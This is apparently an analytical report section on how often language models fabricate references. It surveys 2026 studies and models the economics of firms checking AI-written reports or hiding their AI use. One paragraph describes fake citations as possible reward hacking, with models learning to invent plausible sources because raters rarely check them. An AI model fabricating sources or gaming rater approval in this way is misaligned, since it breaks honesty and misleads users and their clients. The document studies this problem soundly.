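The newest models invent far fewer references than early ones did. In 2023, researchers found that 55% of the references in short literature reviews by ChatGPT were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate for leading models as "at or approaching zero".

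Queen and Zou retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 newer models. They class a finding as expired when no more than a fifth of the original effect remains in the overall trend, and the finding about fake references is among the 22 that expired. A finding can expire by this standard while some models still have the problem, so an employee who uses one of those models is no safer than before.

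In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked each model to supply it without web search. Overall, 55.4% of the responses were fabricated. The worst model, the very small Ministral 3B, fabricated 98.4% of its responses. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated the fewest (10.2%), partly because it declined to answer about half the time. Of the answers it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. The five models first released in 2026 had an average fabrication rate of 35.3%.

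The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Topaz and colleagues tested models released up to May 2026, while Queen and Zou included models from as late as September. Topaz's task was also harder, because the models had to find a reference for a specific passage and give its full details from memory. A model asked to write a literature review can choose papers whose details it can reproduce accurately. An organization's own rate therefore depends on which model its staff use, whether that model can search, and how obscure the subject is.

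Free tools may be improving more slowly. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. The share of citations that were fabricated fell sharply after GPT-3.5 but then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. GPT-5.1 is no longer recent, so current free models may be better.

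Web search reduces errors but has not always eliminated them. The Decoder covered a test that asked models a question about law, medicine, research or programming and then two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. The test counted false statements of every kind, and it also used models that are now outdated.

Some fabrication may persist because of how developers train models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that developers train models to give answers that people rate highly. A fake citation looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't look it up, and most developers skip this check because it is expensive. If so, models learn to invent sources for much the same reason that publishers fail to catch them.

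Published errors were still increasing in the most recent counts. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 3 hallucinated references at a major computing-education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when they appeared in 2.3% of papers. Sakai and colleagues found nearly 300 affected papers in their two-year sample, half of them from the last conference it covered.

Published errors can rise even as models improve, because their number also depends on how many people use AI. If the error rate halves while use triples, errors rise by half. Papers also appear months after their authors write them, so papers at a conference in early 2026 reflect the models of 2025. If the improvement that Queen and Zou measured is widespread, counts of nonexistent references should start to fall in 2027.

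Subtler errors may take their place. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, when the models named a real paper with a working identifier, they got the journal right 97.1% of the time but the full author list only 51.7% of the time. They typically gave the correct first author and invented the others. A quick search will find the paper, so the reference will seem correct. The study did not examine whether the papers supported the passages that cited them, which matters more to a client than the authors' names.

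### Why better models weaken the motive to check

The earlier condition for checking implies that the value of a check is proportional to the error rate. If better models cut the share of reports with a serious error from 5% to 1%, the most the firm should spend on checking a report falls from $800 to $160, so the $200 footnote check would cost more than it saves.

A firm that drops its checks for this reason will produce reports more cheaply, but it will publish as many errors as before, so its clients will be no safer. With the old model and a check that caught 80% of errors, 1% of its reports went out with a serious error, and the rate is the same with the new model and no check.

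Better models also make hiding AI use more attractive. At the lower error rate, the chance that an error exposes the firm's AI use is only about 4% a year even without checks, well below the 10% at which labels start to pay. But a firm that hides its AI use has slightly more reason to keep checking, because exposure would cost it more. The footnote check would be worth about $240 per report to that firm, slightly more than the check costs.

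People may also check less than the error rate justifies. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that if AI is right often enough, people may stop checking facts altogether. An editor who finds a fake source every week can see that checking is worthwhile, but will probably start to skim after a year of finding none.

Cheaper and wider checking could offset all this. If software cuts the cost of the footnote check to $100, the check is worthwhile again at the lower error rate. If outsiders use the same software to examine published reports, and find half of all errors instead of a tenth, the value of checking returns to $800. But the software works best on invented sources, the errors newer models make least often. If the remaining errors are harder to spot, and outsiders find only 5% of them, the value of a check falls to $80.

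Exposure also has to have consequences if it is to make organizations check more. 林 reports that journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the papers in which Topaz's team found fabricated references. A journal that can leave known fabricated references in print without losing readers or authors has little reason to pay for checks.

Checking less is sometimes reasonable, since checking a nearly perfect report wastes money. But at the lower error rate, the footnote check would still be worth $280 to society, based on the earlier estimates of the harm to clients and competitors. It costs $200 and is worth only $160 to a firm that discloses its AI use, so the firm would skip it even though its value to society exceeds its cost.
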